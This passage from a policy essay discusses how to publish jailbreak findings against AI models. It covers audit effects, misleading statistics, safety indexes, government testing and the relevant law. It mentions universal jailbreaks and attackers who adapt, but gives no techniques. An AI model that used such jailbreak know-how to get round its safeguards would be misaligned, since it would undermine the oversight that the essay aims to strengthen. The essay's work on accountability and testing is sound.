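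| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon and Kairos did much worse, with overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, a point made in a commentary in Communications of the ACM. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier result, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. Five companies are also a small sample, and the ones named weren't chosen at random. IBM's 17% is closer to Kairos's result than to Microsoft's.

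Even so, publicity probably explains part of the improvement. The named companies improved quickly, and they improved most for the group the audit had highlighted. Microsoft also described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing to make its software work comparably well on different skin tones.

The result partly applies to jailbreaks. Most leading AI developers can also replace a bad version for everyone at once, and a platform can repeat the same kind of test and publish the second number next to the first so readers can see whether a company responded.

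But a company that fixed its facial analysis software had a better product to sell. An AI developer that blocks a jailbreak may annoy paying customers by refusing more of their harmless questions, so publicity has to overcome a commercial cost that IBM and Microsoft mostly didn't face. Unlike faces, attackers also adapt to the software by looking for a new method when the old one stops working, so an improved score on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts could mean very little. Anyone with the photographs could rerun the facial analysis audit, but readers of a jailbreak record have to trust the people who did the test.

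Amazon's 31% error rate is a good reason to test every leading model, including those with no reported problems. If publicity mainly influences the companies an audit names, a developer that attracts few researchers would feel little pressure to improve.

### Two statistics that mislead

The statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for each model are easy to get wrong, particularly the frequency of jailbreaks and the time to fix them. If researchers had reported twelve severe findings about a model from Elm, an imaginary company, and four about a model from its competitor, Fir, Elm would look three times as bad.

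However, testers spent 3,000 hours on Elm's model and only 200 on Fir's. That is 4 findings per 1,000 hours for Elm and 20 for Fir, so Fir looks five times as bad. The difference is probably not luck. If the two models were equally easy to break, four or more of the 16 findings would turn up in Fir's 200 hours only about 1.5% of the time.

Even the rate can mislead, because testers usually find the easy jailbreaks first. Suppose eight of Elm's twelve findings came in the first 200 hours, and the other four took 2,800 more. After 200 hours of testing each, Elm had eight findings and Fir had four. Elm's overall rate is low mostly because testers kept looking long after they had found the easy jailbreaks.

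The platform can avoid both mistakes by having one team spend 200 hours testing each new model and publish the number of severe findings. Ten models would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time tester. The team should use its own current methods instead of a fixed list of prompts. Results from different years won't be strictly comparable, because the testers will get better, but results from the same few months will be. The platform should count outsiders' reports separately, since nobody knows how many hours were spent by researchers who found nothing.

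Median repair times can also mislead if they leave out findings that are still open. Ten of Elm's findings are more than 60 days old. Elm repaired five of them in 10 days each and has left the other five open for 200 days. Fir repaired all four of its findings in 30 days each. If the platform counts only completed repairs, Elm's median is 10 days and Fir's is 30. Elm appears to be three times as fast as Fir, although half of Elm's older jailbreaks still work.

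The median repair time is unreliable even when it includes findings that are still open. If five findings were each repaired in 10 days and five are still open after 200, the median could be anywhere between 10 and 200 days, and one more finding open that long would push it past 200.

It would be better to publish the share of findings that the developer repaired within 60 days, along with the average number of days that findings stayed open during that period. If $t_i$ is the number of days from notice to repair for finding $i$, the average for $n$ findings is

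$$E_{60} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(t_i,\,60).$$

The platform should include in the average only findings that the developer was notified of at least 60 days ago. An open finding then counts as 60 days, so staff don't have to guess when it will be repaired. Elm's average is $(5 \times 10 + 5 \times 60)/10 = 35$ days.

| Measure | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Severe findings | 12 | 4 |
| Findings per 1,000 hours | 4 | 20 |
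| Findings in the first 200 hours | 8 | 4 |
| Median repair time, without open cases | 10 days | 30 days |
| Repaired within 60 days | 5 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Average days open in the first 60 | 35 | 30 |
| Oldest open finding | 200 days | None |

The oldest open finding needs its own row because the 60-day measures treat a repair on day 61 the same as one on day 400. In every row, the platform should keep counting days after a temporary restriction, or developers would have little reason to finish the repair. It should also report severe and minor findings separately, because otherwise a developer could improve its average by quickly closing minor ones.

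The platform should publish "5 of 10" instead of "50%" so that readers can see how small these numbers are. If Elm's next findings came from the same process, its long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. A difference of one or two repairs is therefore too small to justify ranking developers, though newspapers would probably rank them anyway.

### What the public can read now

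The most prominent comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence for the areas they know and gave each company a letter grade, and the institute averaged the grades. The indicators had no fixed weights. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

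The Index is useful for judging how a company manages risk in general, but it reveals little about jailbreaks. Only one of its 37 indicators covers bug bounties. Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute admits it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

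The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that making companies' practices visible and comparable will push them to meet higher standards. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI scored 2.10 out of 4.3 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and 2.28 a year later. Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32, but Anthropic's score barely changed and xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between the two editions, so small differences may mean nothing.

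Over a similar period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Public grades may be enough to get companies to publish longer safety documents, which takes little effort, but not to pause development, which could lose them their lead. Fixing a jailbreak demands more of a company than publishing a document and less than pausing, so the Index is a reason to expect less from publicity than the facial analysis results suggest.

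The UK's AI Security Institute has published results both with and without the names of the models. In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), it identified five models only by colour names such as Red and Purple, and reported that all of them were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Policymakers could see from this that safeguards across the industry were weak. But customers couldn't identify and avoid the worst model, and each developer could let readers assume that the problem lay mostly with its competitors.

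By contrast, the institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI something specific to answer. Anonymous results may still be worth publishing if developers would otherwise refuse to give testers early access. This reason for anonymity is much weaker once a model is on sale, because outsiders can then test it without the developer's help.

Some of the institute's named results reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 covers the institute's simulated attack on a company's network, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes the institute's cyber tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's summaries. Both cards give much more technical detail than a letter grade, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model could use.

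But the developer writes the card. Brundage and colleagues note that when outside testers use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Cards also vary widely. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 didn't assign the model a risk level, and the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral Large 3. A card also describes the model at launch, so it can't show which jailbreaks people found later or how long they took to fix. A platform's records would show both, and a developer could link to them from the card.

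### How publication could backfire

A developer that dislikes bad publicity can repair its model or make it harder for anyone to find the next flaw. It might narrow its safe harbour, ban more testers or withdraw researchers' access. Companies can also stop cooperating with the people who grade them. In 2026, for the first time since the Index began, xAI didn't complete the Future of Life Institute's survey. That may partly explain its low score, but nobody outside the company knows whether earlier poor grades were the reason it didn't complete the survey.

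A developer gains less by scaring away outside researchers when the platform's own team spends 200 hours attacking every model. The platform would need a way to buy ordinary access, since a hostile developer could close the platform's accounts. If a developer did so, the public record should show that it blocked the test.

Published results should not penalize developers for looking hard for their own flaws. Suppose one developer, Fir, reports ten jailbreaks that its own engineers found, while engineers at another, Elm, don't look for any. Fir would look worse in a simple count. The platform should label self-reported findings and leave them out of comparisons between companies, but still publish how quickly the developer fixed them.

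Publicity also affects testers. A jailbreak of the most famous model gets a researcher much more attention than an equally dangerous jailbreak of a small company's model, so researchers will tend to concentrate on a few products. They may also exaggerate their results or announce them just before a product launch. The platform can counter this by paying the same bounty whichever company is affected and publishing all records in the same plain format on a regular day. Researchers can still promote their work afterwards, but journalists will be able to check their claims against the official grade.

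A model can also have a clean record because it has had little or no testing. If testers spend 40 hours on a model and find nothing, the 95% upper limit on their rate of success is about $3/40$ per hour, or 75 findings per 1,000 hours. That is nearly four times Fir's rate, so the model could still be terrible. After 3,000 hours without a finding, the limit falls to 1 per 1,000 hours. The platform should therefore never display a zero without the hours of testing behind it, and should instead write "No severe findings in 40 hours". Any model with less than 200 hours of testing should carry a warning that it's too early to compare.

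### What the law requires

European and American laws increasingly require developers to test their models and report the results to someone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Most red-team findings aren't incidents, so the reporting duty wouldn't normally cover them.

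Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, and the code lists red teaming among the suitable methods. Evaluations should also be reproducible. Signatories are expected to publish summaries of their safety reports when necessary to manage serious risks, but they may remove sensitive details and needn't list individual jailbreaks.

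Europe also has a new technical standard for AI security, ETSI EN 304 223. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) explains that it requires companies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, test systems before release, and treat major updates as new releases for security purposes. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells help with these tasks, but he acknowledges that the standard isn't itself a legal requirement. He expects it to influence audits and purchasing. A company could meet the disclosure requirement without publishing any flaws, as long as it explains how to report them.

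In the United States, the Future of Life Institute identifies similar duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which it describes as in force or due to take effect. A large developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because a summary is enough, Alder could truthfully report that outside experts had tested its safeguards and that it had dealt with the weaknesses they found, without mentioning the ignored email or the failed first repair. The report accompanies a new model, so it also wouldn't cover a jailbreak found three months later unless the developer updated it.

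California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. These are events such as a death after someone steals a model, or harm from catastrophic misuse, so most red-team findings won't qualify. The office will publish only anonymous totals, so readers won't be able to tell which developers had incidents, the same weakness as with the AI Security Institute's colour names.

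Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. An auditor with access to a developer's files could check whether the developer had ignored reports or graded them too low. The experts who graded companies for the Safety Index welcomed these laws as a real way to hold developers accountable, but warned that the laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously.

None of these provisions requires a developer to publish individual red-team findings or say when it fixed them. A legislature could close much of this gap with a short amendment requiring each large developer to publish a list of every severe finding that an independent body has confirmed, with the dates when the developer was notified and when it fixed the problem. Developers would have to update the list every three months. The prompts would stay secret, and an auditor like those in Illinois could check that the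 list was complete.
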